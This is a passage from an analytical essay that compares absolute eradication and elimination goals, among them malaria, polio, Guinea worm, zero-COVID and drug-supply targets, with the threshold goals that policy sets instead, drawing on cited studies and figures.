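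*Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) describes how eradication became an ideology. A UNICEF official called control "a primitive technique". Programmes dropped older methods, such as draining marshes and preventing mosquito bites, and at first considered antimalarial drugs redundant. International money went only to countries that accepted both WHO's goal and its methods. The planners assumed they already knew everything necessary, so they saw little need for research. They hired new staff partly because experienced malariologists kept adapting the plan to local conditions. *Setting targets for HIV/AIDS* attributes this oversimplification to the campaign's humanitarian appeal and the urgency it created. This is fairly good evidence for the critics of absolute goals, because the enthusiasm that won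 support for the programme also made it rigid.

Even so, *The Global Health System* credits the malaria campaign with considerable success in 25 countries, mostly islands, relatively rich countries and a few poor ones with good health services. In Brazil, cases fell from 6 million to 37,000, according to *Short History of Malaria and Its Eradication in Italy*. But much of the reduction happened where control programmes had already been working well, and the campaign left out most of sub-Saharan Africa from the start.

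The campaign to eradicate malaria ran into several problems. In 1960 researchers confirmed that some malaria parasites could survive chloroquine, the main drug. In southern Mexico, mosquitoes were avoiding walls sprayed with insecticide. The United States, which had provided more than 85 percent of the money in WHO's special malaria account, stopped contributing in 1963.

That same year Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, recorded only 17 cases, six of them local infections. *On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka* (Karunaweera, Galappaththy and Wirth, 2014) recounts that the government halted nearly all spraying in April 1963. New cases appeared within months, and although officials resumed spraying in the affected areas, the country had more than half a million cases by 1969. That year scientists found DDT-resistant mosquitoes there for the first time.

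*Analysis of Historical Trends and Recent Elimination of Malaria from Sri Lanka* blames complacent officials, who disbanded many of the spraying teams. This seems only partly fair, because WHO's plan called for countries to stop spraying once their figures were low enough. WHO's experts had wanted local experience to guide that decision. Campaign managers demanded precise numbers, got them, and treated them as thresholds for moving to the next phase. The worse failure was in surveillance, which Nájera and colleagues say did not react to four years of clear deterioration. (Sri Lanka tried again decades later and has had no local transmission since late 2012.)

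In 1969 WHO's members accepted that malaria eradication was not feasible everywhere in the short term and endorsed control in the meantime. Many donors then lost interest. UNICEF and other agencies moved their support to general health programmes, and severe epidemics followed in the 1970s, particularly in the Indian subcontinent and Turkey. Research had also shrunk, because few people wanted to specialise in a disease that was supposedly about to disappear. The malariologist Ian McGregor wrote that this decline took ten years to halt, and research recovered partly because American troops in Vietnam were catching drug-resistant malaria.

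Countries that eliminated malaria did much better than those that came close. *A sticky situation* (Smith, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) found that the disease had resurged in only 4 of 50 countries that eliminated it, but in 36 of 49 that tried and failed. Travellers kept bringing the parasite into the successful countries, but on average there was only about one local infection for every 25 imported ones.

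The successful countries were richer and had less malaria to begin with, but Smith and colleagues found that these differences only partly explain the pattern. They suggest that elimination may also reinforce itself. People without immunity fall ill when infected, so they seek treatment before they infect many others, and health workers can concentrate on a few outbreaks. If this is right, aiming for zero within one country can be worthwhile even when eradication fails. But it is unclear whether the pattern would hold in places with intense transmission and weak health services.

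### What separated the two campaigns

Much of the difference was biological. Smallpox cases were easy to recognize, whereas people can carry malaria parasites without feeling ill, so a country could have very few reported cases and still have enough carriers to restart an epidemic. The smallpox vaccine protected people for years, and the virus did not evolve resistance to it. Malaria campaigns depended on an insecticide and a drug that both became less effective with use, so each year of delay made success less likely.

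Management also mattered, and the smallpox campaign had learned from the malaria campaign's failure. Its leaders set out principles and examples instead of detailed orders, fitted each national programme into the country's existing health system, and continued to do research. This let them replace mass vaccination with containment when the evidence favoured it. A malaria programme that wanted to change methods risked losing its international funding. Since both campaigns aimed for eradication, that goal can't have required the malaria campaign's rigidity, though it may have encouraged it.

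Smallpox campaigners also knew how to stop transmission in every country that still had the disease, even if some governments lacked the managers to do it. In 1955 nobody knew how to stop malaria transmission in tropical Africa, and opponents of the eradication programme said so at the time. Worldwide malaria eradication was therefore a bad bet from the start, but elimination was a good one for many individual countries, provided they budgeted for indefinite surveillance.

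## The last cases: polio, Guinea worm and zero-COVID

The intensified smallpox campaign took ten years to reach the last natural case, and WHO gave up on near-term malaria eradication after fourteen years. The polio eradication campaign is in its thirty-ninth year, and cases have been close to zero for much of that time, so it offers the best evidence on the effects of an absolute goal when few cases remain.

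In 1988, WHO's member states resolved to eradicate polio by 2000. The disease was then paralysing an estimated 350,000 people a year. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership that includes WHO, UNICEF, the CDC and the service club Rotary International, missed that deadline and later ones in 2005, 2012 and 2018. Its current targets are 2027 for wild polio and 2029 for outbreaks that come from the vaccine itself. Cases have nevertheless fallen by more than 99.9 percent. Two of the three types of wild poliovirus are gone, and the third, type 1, remains endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

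Wild polio cases rose from six in 2021 to 99 in 2024. By July 2026, Pakistan had recorded three cases that year and Afghanistan seven, and WHO's regional director called the next six to 12 months critical (Ahmed, *WHO sees ‘historic opportunity’ to end polio in Pakistan*, 2026). By late October, Afghanistan had 42, twice its total for all of 2025 (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026). Pakistan reached ten in late November (IANS, *Pakistan reports 10th polio case in 2026 from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa*, 2026). Afghan health authorities blame the mass return of refugees from Pakistan. They may be right, but Taliban restrictions on house-to-house vaccination have also left many children unprotected.

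Vaccine-derived outbreaks have paralysed more people than wild polio in most recent years, though they are shrinking. Paul (2026) reports that WHO's African Region had a third fewer detections in 2026 and closed five outbreaks (*Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%, WHO says*).

Donors and governments have spent more than $20 billion on the campaign. GPEI planned to cut its 2026 budget by about 40 percent as the United States and other governments reduced foreign aid. Donors pledged another $1.9 billion in December 2025, but *The Fight To Save What Polio Eradication Built* (Adepoju, 2026) describes countries having to decide which parts of the polio system to keep as funding falls.

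### Why the last cases cost so much

By July 2026, Pakistan had recorded three polio cases that year. It had more than 400,000 polio workers, over 12,500 sites reporting sudden paralysis and 127 sites testing the environment for the virus. Costs don't fall in proportion to cases, because vaccinators can't know which few children would be paralysed and so have to reach every child who could catch polio. Most infections also go unnoticed, because type 1 poliovirus paralyses only about one in 200 of the people it infects. Three cases therefore suggest around 600 infections.

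Many of the remaining unvaccinated children live in areas with fighting or in families that refuse the vaccine, and some vaccinators mark children's fingers without giving them a dose.

Cost per remaining case is a poor guide to whether to stop an eradication programme, because it leaves out the cases that would occur without the spending. If a programme spends $800 million a year when 40 cases remain, it spends $20 million per remaining case. The same money could save many more children from measles or malaria, but without the programme there would be more than 40 cases.

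Thompson and Tebbens (2007), in *Eradication versus Control for Poliomyelitis*, compared the costs and cases expected from controlling polio with those expected from eradicating it. They estimated that relying on routine immunization alone would cost more than $3.5 billion over 20 years and could lead to about 200,000 paralytic cases a year in low-income countries. Holding cases to about 1,500 a year could cost around $10 billion. As long as eradication was technically achievable, it had lower total costs and fewer cases than control, even if achieving it cost several billion dollars more. A wavering commitment, in which donors cut back whenever cases fell, led to failure, higher costs and many more cases.

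The argument still has force, but it depends heavily on whether eradication is "technically achievable". The campaign has spent more than $10 billion since that paper came out and has not finished. That money can't be recovered, so donors can reasonably ask only whether the next few billion would be worthwhile. But the answer can be yes every year, because finishing always looks cheap compared with a resurgence if planners assume the end is near, as polio's planners repeatedly have. Donors should at least lower their estimate of the chance of success after each missed deadline.

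The payoff is also smaller than it was for smallpox. After eradication, countries will save on mass campaigns and outbreak response, but they will need to keep giving children an injected polio vaccine for years.

### The 2016 vaccine switch

The oral polio vaccine, which has nearly eradicated polio, is cheap, easy to give and good at stopping transmission, but it contains live, weakened virus. Very rarely, it paralyses a recipient or a close contact. Where few people are immune, the vaccine virus can also spread from child to child for months and regain its ability to paralyse. Countries therefore have to stop using the oral vaccine to finish eradicating polio.

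The original vaccine covered all three types of poliovirus. Nobody had detected wild type 2 since 1999, but GPEI's *OPV Cessation* attributes over 90 percent of cases in vaccine-derived outbreaks, and up to 38 percent of cases in vaccine recipients and their contacts, to the vaccine's type 2 component. The component appeared to be doing more harm than good. In April 2016, in what became known as the switch, 155 countries and territories replaced the three-type vaccine (tOPV) with one covering only types 1 and 3 (bOPV) within two weeks.

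GPEI had set readiness criteria in advance. Molodecky and Sutter (2024), in *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV*, checked how far the programme had met them. It had met some in full, including official confirmation that wild type 2 was gone, but others only in part:

| Criterion | What happened |
|---|---|
| No persistent type 2 outbreaks | Countries had stopped nearly all the outbreaks they knew of, but at least three others were spreading undetected, in Somalia, Syria and the Philippines |
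| At least one dose of injected vaccine in every country's routine schedule | GPEI had secured only about half the doses it needed, and 20 countries started late |
| High immunity to type 2 everywhere | Immunity was high overall, but there were pockets of low immunity and no clear benchmark for "high" |
| A stockpile of type 2 vaccine for outbreaks | GPEI settled on 519 million doses, down from a planned 750 million, because it expected fewer outbreaks each year |
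| Destruction of leftover three-type vaccine | Most countries checked fewer than 30 percent of local health facilities |

GPEI went ahead despite knowing about the shortage of injected vaccine. Evaluations soon afterwards reported that countries had largely met the criteria, and they generally presented the switch as a success. For two years the results seemed to support this, with type 2 cases in only four countries.

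Pakistan and Syria stopped their outbreaks quickly with large vaccination campaigns, but Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) did not. Health workers had to fight type 2 outbreaks with a live type 2 vaccine, and where they missed too many children, that vaccine started new outbreaks. In the eight years after the switch, the DRC had 26 outbreak strains, 22 of which came from vaccine used inside the country.

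Between the third and fourth years, cases rose from 84 in seven countries to 544 in 21. The programme used only about 110 million doses in each of those years, because the stockpile was running low and the new rules for containing type 2 virus had led manufacturers to stop making bulk vaccine. In the fifth year there were more than 1,000 cases. By then, many countries had delayed their response to wait for a more genetically stable vaccine.

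The final evaluation, published in September 2024, concluded that "the switch was a failure." Vaccine-derived type 2 virus had paralysed more than 3,300 children in 43 countries, and GPEI had spent over $1.8 billion on outbreak response. An April draft by Molodecky and Sutter (2024), *Evaluation of the Switch from trivalent Oral Poliovirus Vaccine (tOPV) to bivalent*, had called the switch "an unqualified failure". The draft also blamed leaders' "inability or unwillingness" to recognize how serious the problem was, whereas the final version mentions only inability. Since GPEI commissioned the evaluation and a partner agency paid for it, even the milder verdict deserves a lot of weight.

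GPEI accepted the findings about poor implementation but defended the original decision as based on the best evidence available at the time. It also pointed out that type 2 cases fell by about 60 percent between 2020 and 2023.

Molodecky and Sutter compare the 3,300 cases with 318 in the six years or so before the switch, roughly a tenfold increase. That comparison leaves out the vaccine-caused paralysis that the switch prevented. The old vaccine paralysed an estimated 200 to 400 recipients and contacts a year. If up to 38 percent of those cases came from type 2, the switch could have prevented about 600 to 1,200 over eight years. About 400 outbreak cases would also have occurred without the switch, at the earlier rate. On this rough reckoning, the switch paralysed about 1,700 to 2,300 more children than it spared, a terrible result for a measure meant to end type 2 polio.

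### All or nothing

Molodecky and Sutter call eradication "unforgiving and an all-or-nothing goal", so even a reduction of more than 99.9 percent in wild polio "still qualifies as a failure". This is correct as a definition but a bad measure of the campaign's value, and they don't use it as one. They say the failure of the switch must be weighed against the more than 20 million children who can walk because of the programme.

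The all-or-nothing view is more accurate for the switch itself. Once countries withdrew the type 2 vaccine, each new group of children grew up with little immunity to type 2 infection, so any surviving virus could spread more easily. Eliminating most of the type 2 virus, but not all of it, was therefore worse than not making the switch. Reducing wild polio cases by vaccination is different because every step protects someone.

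The goal also affected how staff ranked threats. Vaccine-derived virus spreads and paralyses just as wild virus does, but for years the programme treated wild virus as the priority and outbreaks from the vaccine as a rare side effect of trying to eradicate it. Molodecky and Sutter found that this view had spread to field operations and made the response to vaccine-derived outbreaks less urgent. They think the programme would be in a substantially different position if it had treated both types of virus with the same urgency.

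The evaluation recommends that before GPEI withdraws the remaining oral vaccine, it should define success and failure and decide what it will do if the withdrawal fails. It should then review progress every three months and reach a final verdict after two years. GPEI had none of this in place for the 2016 withdrawal, and its strict containment rules made it hard to bring the old vaccine back. The evaluation therefore also recommends that GPEI keep buying outbreak vaccine for more than five years after the next withdrawal and consider starting that withdrawal in low-risk regions.

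This is good advice, but the choice of measure matters. A two-year review based only on case counts might well have passed the 2016 switch, since only four countries had cases. Molodecky and Sutter also propose that GPEI show it can end outbreaks within six months of classifying them as persistent. That test would probably have flagged Nigeria and Congo by 2018.

### Whether zero brought in money

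The polio campaign supports the claim that an absolute goal mobilizes resources. In 2012 there were 223 wild polio cases, and the following year donors pledged $4 billion towards a six-year budget of $5.5 billion. Measles, which has regional elimination goals but no global eradication goal, killed about 122,000 people in 2012. The main international partnership against it had raised only a little over $1 billion since 2001. This comparison exaggerates the funding gap, because governments and the vaccine fund Gavi also pay for measles vaccination. Still, the number of people each disease harms can't explain why donors gave so much to fight polio.

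Polio funding also continued through decades when few cases remained, as supporters of absolute goals would predict. In 2016 and 2017, polio took up about a fifth of WHO's budget.

The eradication goal may not be the only reason for polio's funding, though. Rotary began raising money for polio vaccination in 1985, three years before governments adopted the goal, and its members have lobbied for the campaign ever since. Smallpox eradication had no such backers and struggled to raise money. Yaws has had a new eradication goal since 2012 and has attracted very little funding. A goal of zero probably helps committed supporters raise money and continue raising it, but it doesn't create those supporters.

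Critics had long worried that polio campaigns would draw staff and attention away from routine childhood vaccination. In 1995 a commission led by the public health scholar Carl Taylor concluded that polio eradication had mostly strengthened health systems in the Americas. It was less confident about poorer regions with weaker services.

Closser and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Polio Eradication on Routine Immunization and Primary Health Care*, looked for effects in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. They statistically compared the intensity of polio campaigns with coverage of routine vaccines and maternal care, and found no compelling evidence of widespread effects in either direction. They also interviewed and observed health workers in seven countries. In many places the campaign had improved disease surveillance and vaccine refrigeration when local policymakers took the initiative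 to use it for those purposes. Interrupted services and public dissatisfaction appeared mainly in districts with many campaigns a year.

So neither side's strongest claim holds on average. But districts with many campaigns a year are often the places where polio has been hardest to stop, which means the damage probably gets worse as a programme nears zero cases.

Weak routine services then hurt the polio campaign itself. Molodecky and Sutter found that GPEI and WHO kept setting targets for better routine coverage but made little progress. Egypt, where coverage was above 95 percent, had type 2 virus in its sewage for about two years without any cases of paralysis. Congo, where coverage was as low as 38 percent, had more than 700 cases. A programme less focused on ending transmission might have put more into routine immunization, which protects children even when the virus keeps circulating.

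### Guinea worm

The campaign against Guinea worm is cheaper than the one against polio, and the disease is less deadly. People swallow the larvae in drinking water, and about a year later a worm up to a metre long emerges painfully through the skin. There is no vaccine or cure. Health workers and village volunteers hand out water filters, treat ponds and keep patients out of the water, where the worm would release new larvae.

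The eradication campaign has cut Guinea worm cases from about 3.5 million in 1986 to 15 in 2024 and a provisional 10 in 2025. Its first target date for eradication was 1995, and the current one is 2030.

Fitzpatrick, Sankara and colleagues (2017), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of an Eradication Programme in the End Game*, estimated that eradicating Guinea worm would cost about $11 per case averted from 1986 to 2030. The final stage is much more expensive per case, because the programme still costs tens of millions of dollars a year when only about ten human cases remain. They concluded that eradication could still be better value than control, depending on how much a funder would pay to prevent a year of disability.

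Animals are the biggest threat to that conclusion. The task force that judged Guinea worm eradicable in 1993 believed it had no important animal host. But since 2012, workers in Chad have found many infected dogs, and in 2025 there were more than 600 known animal infections across several countries. Villagers now tie up their dogs and bury fish guts so animals won't eat them. WHO won't certify the disease as eradicated until animal infections stop too, which could take much longer than ending the human cases.

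Falling short of eradication would do less harm with Guinea worm than in the polio switch. People who filter their water are no more vulnerable than before if the campaign fails, and a worm that takes a year to emerge can't cause an explosive epidemic. Donors can therefore keep trying for longer, provided they don't count on eradication saving money soon.

### Two exits from zero-COVID

New Zealand and China both tried to eliminate COVID-19 within their borders. Neither could make elimination permanent while the virus circulated elsewhere, so each needed a way to end the policy.

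New Zealand locked down in March 2020, closed its border to most travellers and had no known active cases by June. On 12 August 2021 the government published a plan to reopen gradually in 2022, once enough people were vaccinated. The more contagious Delta variant broke out in Auckland days later, and seven weeks of lockdown did not get cases back to zero. In October Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern announced that the country would move away from elimination. The government kept restrictions in place while people got vaccinated, and by mid-December about 90 percent of those aged 12 and over had received two doses. A large Omicron wave followed in early 2022.

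*Estimating Excess Mortality during the COVID-19 Pandemic in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Plank, Senanayake and Lyon) estimates that there were about 1,040 more deaths than expected from 2020 to 2023, or 0.7 percent. This excess is so small that the true figure could be negative. Deaths were lower than expected in 2020 and 2021, partly because the border closure and lockdowns also kept out flu. The absolute goal of elimination clearly did a great deal of good while it lasted, but New Zealand had unusual advantages as a remote island country, so its results don't prove that elimination would have worked elsewhere.

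China kept its "dynamic zero-COVID" policy for about a year longer. It used mass testing, forced quarantine and lockdowns of whole cities, which became harder to sustain once Omicron arrived. In November 2022, protests spread across the country after a deadly apartment fire in Ürümqi. Many people blamed the deaths on lockdown barriers. The government dropped most of its controls on 7 December, at the start of winter, when only about 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster.

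Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy*, estimated that 1.87 million excess deaths (range 0.71 to 4.43 million) occurred among people aged 30 and over in the two months after the policy ended. They had to rely on obituaries from three universities and internet search data. The government had reported about 60,000 hospital deaths for the first five weeks.

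Even 1.87 million deaths is about 1.3 per 1,000 people, well below the American toll of more than 3 per 1,000. Zero-COVID may therefore have saved many lives in China overall, though it severely harmed people's freedom and livelihoods. But a large share of the deaths when the policy ended was probably avoidable. Seven months earlier, *Modeling Transmission of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron in China* (Cai, Deng et al., 2022) had projected about 1.55 million deaths if Omicron spread without controls, most of them among unvaccinated people. The government had the time and the vaccines to protect more of these people before it lifted controls. But because it had punished local officials for outbreaks, they had a strong reason to spend money on testing and quarantine, and much less reason to prepare old people for the end of a policy that nobody was supposed to question.

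## Drug-free targets and suppliers who adapt

An absolute goal works differently against a market than against a disease. India made every other country a little safer by getting rid of smallpox, but when a country gets rid of opium poppy, opium becomes scarcer and its price rises, which gives farmers elsewhere more reason to plant it. The reward for staying in the market grows with each such success and would be greatest for the last remaining supplier.

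Suppose two regions each supply 50 tonnes of a drug a year at $1,000 a kilogram, and one stops all production. For every 10 percent rise in price, users (many of them dependent) buy 5 tonnes less and growers in the other region supply 5 tonnes more. The price settles 50 percent higher, and users buy 75 tonnes a year, all from the second region. Eliminating 50 tonnes of production has reduced use by only 25 tonnes. Annual sales have risen from $100 million to $112.5 million, and the second region's income has more than doubled. If its growers have time to expand and can supply 10 tonnes more for each 10 percent rise in price, use falls only to about 83 tonnes.

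The campaign in this example still did some good. In practice, the share of the loss that suppliers replace varies with the drug and the period. Suppliers can also change routes or products. According to UNRIC's *Europe, the world's second-largest market for cocaine* (2026), traffickers shifted in 2024 from large shipments through Antwerp and Rotterdam to smaller ports in southwestern Europe.

### Deadlines for a drug-free world

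Governments have long set dates for ending drug use. The UN's 1961 drug convention allowed 15 years to abolish "quasi-medical" opium use and 25 years to end coca chewing, as Jelsma (2003) recounts in *Drugs in the UN system*. In 1988 the US Congress declared it government policy to create a drug-free America by 1995. In 1995, the federal household survey estimated that 12.8 million Americans had used an illegal drug in the past month.

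The slogan of the UN's 1998 special session was "A Drug Free World – We Can Do It!" Pino Arlacchi, who ran the UN drug programme, wanted member states to endorse his plan to wipe out coca and opium poppy in eight countries by 2008. They never endorsed it, but their declaration kept his deadline for "eliminating or significantly reducing" coca, cannabis and opium poppy.

The word "or" made it easy to sign, because governments could point to the first half of the phrase if they believed in a drug-free world and to the second half if they didn't. Nobody defined "significantly", so almost any decrease would have counted as success.

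Jelsma, of the Transnational Institute, a research group critical of prohibition, argues that hardliners kept the session from evaluating past policy. Mexico had wanted the session to reflect on what was going wrong. But in 1996 the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, the UN's main drug policy body, blocked an expert review of how the treaties classify cannabis and coca leaf. It also blocked a study of decriminalization, after delegates objected that such research "might send wrong signals". The next year, several countries proposed a review by independent experts. The United States and Britain objected to the word "independent", and the panel was eventually made up of national delegates, including the officials who chaired the preparations for the session.

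Jelsma is a partisan, but much of his evidence comes from UN records. The most telling is a 1995 speech in which Uruguay's delegate warned that any "unjustified review of the validity of goals will only undermine our commitment". People who think like this will see evaluation as disloyal, and absolute goals make such thinking more likely. Still, the hardliners didn't get everything they wanted from the session. It also adopted principles on reducing demand, under which programmes should reduce "the adverse consequences of drug abuse" as well as prevent drug use.

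Officials did foresee that drug crops could move to new areas. Two months after the session, the United Nations' *Implementation of the Global Programme of Action adopted by the General Assembly* (1998) described plans for a monitoring system to detect such moves.

Over the next decade opium production doubled and cocaine production rose by 20 percent, according to UN figures that TNI, Jelsma's institute, cited in 2008. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) admitted in *UNGASS—ten years on* that the world had "fallen short", but argued that governments had contained the problem. Coca had declined in Peru and Bolivia in the 1990s and in Colombia after 2000, and opium had declined in Myanmar and Laos. By then 92 percent of illicit opium came from Afghanistan, mostly from five provinces with an insurgency.

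Part of that list looks like displacement. Coca cultivation in Colombia grew rapidly after 1994, while Peru and Bolivia were having their success. The timing doesn't prove that one caused the other, but local successes are less convincing when the world total keeps rising.

The containment argument is stronger for drug use than for crops. Jelsma argues that the UN has its priorities wrong, citing WHO figures in which illicit drugs account for 0.6 percent of the world's lost years of healthy life, and alcohol and tobacco together account for 6.1 percent. A defender of prohibition could reply that illicit drugs do less harm partly because they are illegal. Neither side can test this without knowing how much harm heroin would do if it were as easy to buy as beer.

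In 2009 governments set a new deadline of 2019 to "eliminate or reduce significantly and measurably" the supply of and demand for drugs. *Edging forward* (Bridge, Hallam and colleagues, 2021) reports that by 2014 ministers were describing supply and demand as "largely stable", although their target was to reduce both. In 2019 they promised to "work towards the elimination" of illicit crops. Governments had kept the goal after missing two deadlines, and neither failure had obliged them to reconsider it.

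UNODC's *Trends in coca cultivation and cocaine manufacture* puts cocaine output in 2024 at a record 4,100 tonnes, more than four times the 2014 level, and the area under coca at 385,100 hectares, almost three times the 2014 level. Since output grew faster than area, producers must be getting at least a third more cocaine from each hectare. A government that measures progress in hectares would miss this increase. But the expansion has slowed, from 35 percent in 2021 to 2 percent in 2024, and LatinNews' *Peru bucks Andean trend of rising coca cultivation* (2026) reports a third consecutive annual decline in Peru.

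### Spraying coca in Colombia

The best causal evidence on crop destruction comes from a diplomatic dispute between Ecuador and Colombia. Ecuador complained that Colombian planes spraying herbicide on coca near the border were harming people and farmland on its side. Colombia agreed to stop spraying within 10 km of the border from the start of 2006. It broke the agreement late that year, sprayed less in 2007 and stopped completely in 2008.

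In *On the Effects of Enforcement on Illegal Markets*, Mejía, Restrepo and Rozo used satellite data to compare one-kilometre squares just inside and just outside the protected band. Other policies and conditions did not change abruptly at the 10 km line, so any sudden difference in coca there probably came from the spraying. The chance of spraying was about 10 percentage points higher just outside the band, and farmers there planted 0.3 hectares less coca per square kilometre, which works out at 0.03 hectares less for each hectare sprayed. A second method, which compared squares in the band with similar ones 10 to 20 km from the border before and after 2006, gave a reduction of 0.022 hectares per hectare sprayed.

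Even on the larger estimate, the government had to spray about 33 hectares a year to get rid of one hectare of coca. Spraying cost the United States about $750 a hectare, and Colombia spent another $2.20 for every American dollar, mostly on protecting the crews. The two governments were therefore paying about $79,200 a year to remove one hectare. The table shows what Mejía and colleagues report for the cost of reducing cocaine by one kilogram:

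| Policy | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Subsidizing aerial spraying (cost to the United States alone) | $1.6 million |
| Interdiction in Colombia | $175,000 |
| Prevention in the United States | $68,750 |
| Treatment in the United States | $8,250 |

A kilogram of pure cocaine sold for $100,000 to $150,000 on American streets, so buying the drug and burning it would have been much cheaper than spraying, if buying it did not encourage people to make more. These figures come from different studies and count slightly different things, but the gap between spraying and treatment is too large for that to matter much. The true cost of spraying is probably even higher, because some farmers will have moved their coca elsewhere.

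Spraying did deter farmers from growing coca, which some earlier studies had doubted, but it deterred very few. Colombia sprayed an average of 128,000 hectares a year. If the border estimates hold for the whole country, this reduced coca by only 2,800 to 3,800 hectares.

Colombia suspended aerial spraying in 2015, and two years later coca covered 171,000 hectares, almost four times the 2013 area. *Good Incentives, Bad Timing* (Mejía, Prem and Vargas, 2019) describes how the US government pressed Colombia to start spraying again. But the border estimates suggest that the end of spraying can explain only a small part of the increase. The Colombian government had also announced payments for farmers who gave up coca, which gave people a reason to plant some first.

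### The Taliban's opium bans

The Taliban have twice come close to eliminating the world's largest opium crop. In July 2000 their leader, Mullah Omar, banned poppy growing. Farrell and Thorne (2005) found in *Where have all the flowers gone?* that the poppy area in Taliban territory fell by 99 percent, and credited threats, forced eradication and public punishment. Jelsma replied in *Learning Lessons from the Taliban Opium Ban* that farmers in the south had obeyed almost completely with "hardly any direct enforcement". The two accounts may be compatible, since threats from a regime with the Taliban's reputation seldom need much enforcement.

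The motive is also in dispute. A UN panel accused the Taliban of trying to prop up prices after a glut, as Stephen Farrell (2001) reported in *Taleban Poppy Purge Wins Few Allies*. The ban lasted one season. American-led forces drove the Taliban from power in late 2001, and farmers planted about 74,000 hectares for the 2002 harvest, nearly as much as before the ban.

The second ban, in April 2022, was harder to carry out because there was almost three times as much poppy. USIP, a research institute founded by the US Congress, describes a campaign in stages. The Taliban let farmers harvest the crop already in the fields, then destroyed the smaller spring and summer crops as a warning. Before the autumn planting they combined persuasion with threats, so most farmers didn't sow poppy. Traders could still sell old opium, and landowners who had stored some profited as its price rose. This gave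 influential people a reason to tolerate the ban.

In Helmand, the main growing province, poppy cultivation fell from 129,640 hectares in 2022 to 740 in 2023. UNODC estimated a national drop of 95 percent. USIP's *Understanding the Implications of the Taliban's Opium Ban in Afghanistan* relies instead on satellite estimates from the mapping firm Alcis, which show a drop of nearly 90 percent in 2023 and a further 67 percent in 2024. No elected Afghan government had achieved a comparable reduction, even with billions of dollars in foreign help.

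The ban cost the farm economy more than $1 billion a year while aid was shrinking. Farmers and labourers bore the losses, and Crisis Group found that women were particularly affected. Farmers mostly switched to wheat, which doesn't earn enough to support a family with little land. Its one advantage is that farmers can easily switch back.

In 2026, poppy cultivation in Afghanistan rose from about 10,000 hectares to more than 43,000, and opium production from about 300 tonnes to nearly 1,500. Global Issues' *Afghanistan opium production jumps fivefold as farmers find ways round Taliban ban* (2026) describes farmers hiding poppy in fields of cereals and behind compound walls. Farmers told Bjelica about debts, water shortages and poor returns from legal crops (*Afghan Opium Poppy Cultivation on the Rise*, 2026). A Taliban spokesman rejected the UN's findings, according to Pajhwok Afghan News'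 *UNODC reports rise in opium poppy cultivation, production in Afghanistan* (2026). Some caution is reasonable, because UNODC's sampling works badly when poppy is rare, and USIP considers the increase UNODC reported for 2024 spurious. But the fourfold rise in 2026 is much larger than the one reported for 2024.

High prices explain why farmers take the risk. Opium sold for about $500 a kilogram in 2026, compared with less than $100 before the ban. At the average yield, a hectare of poppy was worth roughly $17,000. The 2026 crop was worth about $750 million, more than the 6,800 tonnes produced in 2021 could have sold for at pre-ban prices.

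Growers also moved abroad. Bjelica and Himmat report in *Migrating Poppy Cultivation* that Afghan farmers went to Pakistan after both bans. Mansfield (2026), in *The return of the Golden Crescent?*, describes large plots of drip-irrigated poppy in Iran's Sistan Baluchistan province, which are new to the region. Myanmar's output rose from 420 tonnes in 2021 to more than 1,000 in 2025.

Myanmar's increase, however, replaced only about a tenth of what Afghanistan had stopped producing. UNODC's *Illicit crop cultivation* puts the world's poppy area in 2025 at 63 percent below its 2022 level. That drop is hard to reconcile with the claim that suppressing a drug in one country just moves production to another. A determined government with firm control of its territory can greatly reduce world supply for several years, if it is willing to impoverish its own people.

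Whether drug users benefited is much less clear. Stockpiles kept heroin flowing to Europe, and UNODC saw early signs of a shortage there only in 2026. Traffickers seem to be turning to synthetic opioids such as nitazenes, according to UN News' *Global drug use reaches record high as increasingly potent synthetic drugs spread* (2026), and some of these are stronger than fentanyl. A successful poppy ban could therefore lead to more deaths than the heroin would have caused.

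USIP argues that only long-term rural development can make such reductions last. Thailand is the usual example, because over about three decades it replaced most of its opium with other crops and better roads and services. (Its attempt to end the methamphetamine trade in 2003 was much faster and far bloodier.)

### Treating traffickers as terrorists

In February 2025 the US government designated eight Latin American criminal groups, including six Mexican cartels, as foreign terrorist organizations. On 2 September American forces destroyed a boat from Venezuela that they said was carrying drugs, killing 11 people. By the end of the year, more than 30 such strikes had killed over 100 people. Many legal scholars consider the killings unlawful, because the suspects were not fighting a war against the United States. In December President Trump declared fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction, and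 in January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, to face drug charges in New York.

The case for the strikes is that they deter smuggling. Smugglers treat a lost cargo as a business expense, but crews may refuse to sail if they expect to die. That could well be true on some routes. But Trump's claim that each boat destroyed saves 25,000 American lives cannot be true, because destroying thirty boats would then have saved 750,000 people, about seven times as many as died of overdoses in the worst year on record.

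The strikes also target the wrong drug. Smugglers in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific carry mostly cocaine, but most American overdose deaths are caused by fentanyl, which comes mainly from Mexico by land. The latest UN figures on cocaine production are for 2024, so they can't show whether the strikes have reduced supply. Even a sharp drop in seizures at sea wouldn't prove that supply had fallen, since traffickers may have switched to containers or aircraft.

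American overdose deaths continued to fall in 2025, but nearly three quarters of the decline since the 2022 peak had happened by the end of 2024, before the government designated any cartel a terrorist organization. Explanations for the decline include wider use of the overdose-reversal drug naloxone, better access to treatment, and the earlier deaths of many of the people at highest risk.

Another explanation supports attacking supply. Peter Reuter, Jonathan Caulkins and others argued in *Science* in January 2026 that fentanyl became scarcer from about the middle of 2023. They pointed to lower purity and a similar fall in deaths in Canada, and suggested that Chinese controls on precursor chemicals might be responsible. If they are right, pressure on a few chemical suppliers did more than spraying fields ever has, though traffickers may yet find other suppliers. That pressure would also have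 worked before the military campaign began, and without a promise of victory.

### Reducing harm instead

Harm reduction aims to prevent death and disease among people who use drugs, whether or not they stop using them. Its methods include clean needles, naloxone, and treatment with methadone or similar medicines. At the 1998 session, Canada's delegate said the country's long-term goal was to reduce harm, which is in effect a threshold goal.

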